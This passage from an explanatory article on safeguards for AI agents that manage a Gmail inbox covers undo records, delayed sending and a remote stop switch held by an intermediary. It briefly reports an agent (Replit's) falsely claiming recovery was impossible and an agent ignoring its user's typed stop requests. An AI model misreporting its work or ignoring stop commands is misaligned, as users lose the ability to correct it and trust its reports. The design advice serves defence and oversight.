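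| Move to trash | Yes, until someone empties the trash or Gmail does so, normally after 30 days | Grouped list before the action |
| Delete permanently | No | Leave the command out |
| Send | No, once the message has left | Show the address and full text, then delay sending |

Carelessly undoing even a label change can cause new damage. Suppose 40 of Lee's messages already have the label "Housing" and a program adds it to all 300 messages in the inbox. If "Undo" simply removes the label from all 300, Lee loses the original 40 labels. The program needs to record each message's labels before it changes them so that "Undo" can restore them.

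Undo also has to account for changes made since the original action. If the tenant has since sorted some of the messages by hand, restoring the old labels would overwrite that work. Kunkel and Doosthosseini's prototype offers to reverse a change only while the item is still in the state the change produced. For a large batch, a mail program could check each message separately and list those it did not restore.

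Sending is the hardest case, because the recipient's copy is out of reach. Gmail's "Undo Send" works by waiting up to 30 seconds before the message leaves, so it cancels a message instead of recalling it. A program that sends through Gmail's programming interface doesn't get this pause, and the intermediary that holds the token would have to provide it:

```
when the user approves a reply:
    store the exact reply
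    send_time = now + 10 minutes
    show "Sending at 14:15 [Cancel]"

at send_time:
    if the user has not cancelled:
        send the stored reply
        after Gmail confirms, show "Sent"
```

A delay gives the tenant time to notice a duplicate reply or a script that has queued fifty messages. It won't help if the page still displays Ashlee as Lee, because the tenant has no reason to cancel, so the waiting message should show the full address. Ten minutes may be too long for a reply to a plumber standing at the door, so the tenant also needs a way to send at once.

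### Undo as the main safeguard

GoEX, which Shishir Patil and colleagues described in 2024, runs actions chosen by a language model, then lets the user inspect the result and undo it. Their reason was that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action. For example, a tenant may struggle to predict what a filing rule will do to 300 emails, but can quickly see that Lee's messages are in the wrong folder. If an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage in advance, for instance through narrow permissions.

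Undo works well for labels and archiving but poorly for email that has already been sent. The user also has to notice the mistake before the undo period ends. If the software trashes a message and the user looks for it two months later, a 30-day undo option can no longer restore it.

A model can also make mistakes when it writes the code to undo an action, so the host should supply tested undo code for each common mail action. The user should be able to run that code without asking the model, because the model may generate a false claim that recovery is impossible, as Replit's agent did.

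*Securing Computer-Use Agents* advises using drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where possible. For example, a program that moves old newsletters to a folder called "To delete" gives the tenant a week to object, so the first decision doesn't have to be perfect.

### Stopping the software from any device

When Yue told her agent to stop from her phone, her messages were only further text for the model to read. A dependable stop control has to work on the actions themselves. If an intermediary holds the token, it can check a stop setting before each request:

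```
when any request to change the mailbox arrives:
    if stop is on:
        refuse it
```

The user could switch this setting on from any phone or browser. Because it is on the intermediary's server, it would work even if the model ignored every message or the computer running the agent didn't respond. It should also hold back delayed emails.

Products don't always offer this much control. Google warns that users who are offline when a scheduled action runs may be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended task, and it advises against scheduling sensitive tasks. A user with Gemini Spark on a Mac can ask Gemini to act on that computer from another device. This makes it more important to be able to stop Gemini remotely, because the user may be nowhere near the Mac.

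Disconnecting the app in the Google account's settings works as an emergency stop when the product has none, and it can be done from any browser. But it also cuts off harmless functions and may interrupt a job halfway. If 140 of 300 messages are already in the trash, the tenant needs a record of those 140 to restore them. The intermediary should therefore log each change as it happens and keep the log available after the connection ends.
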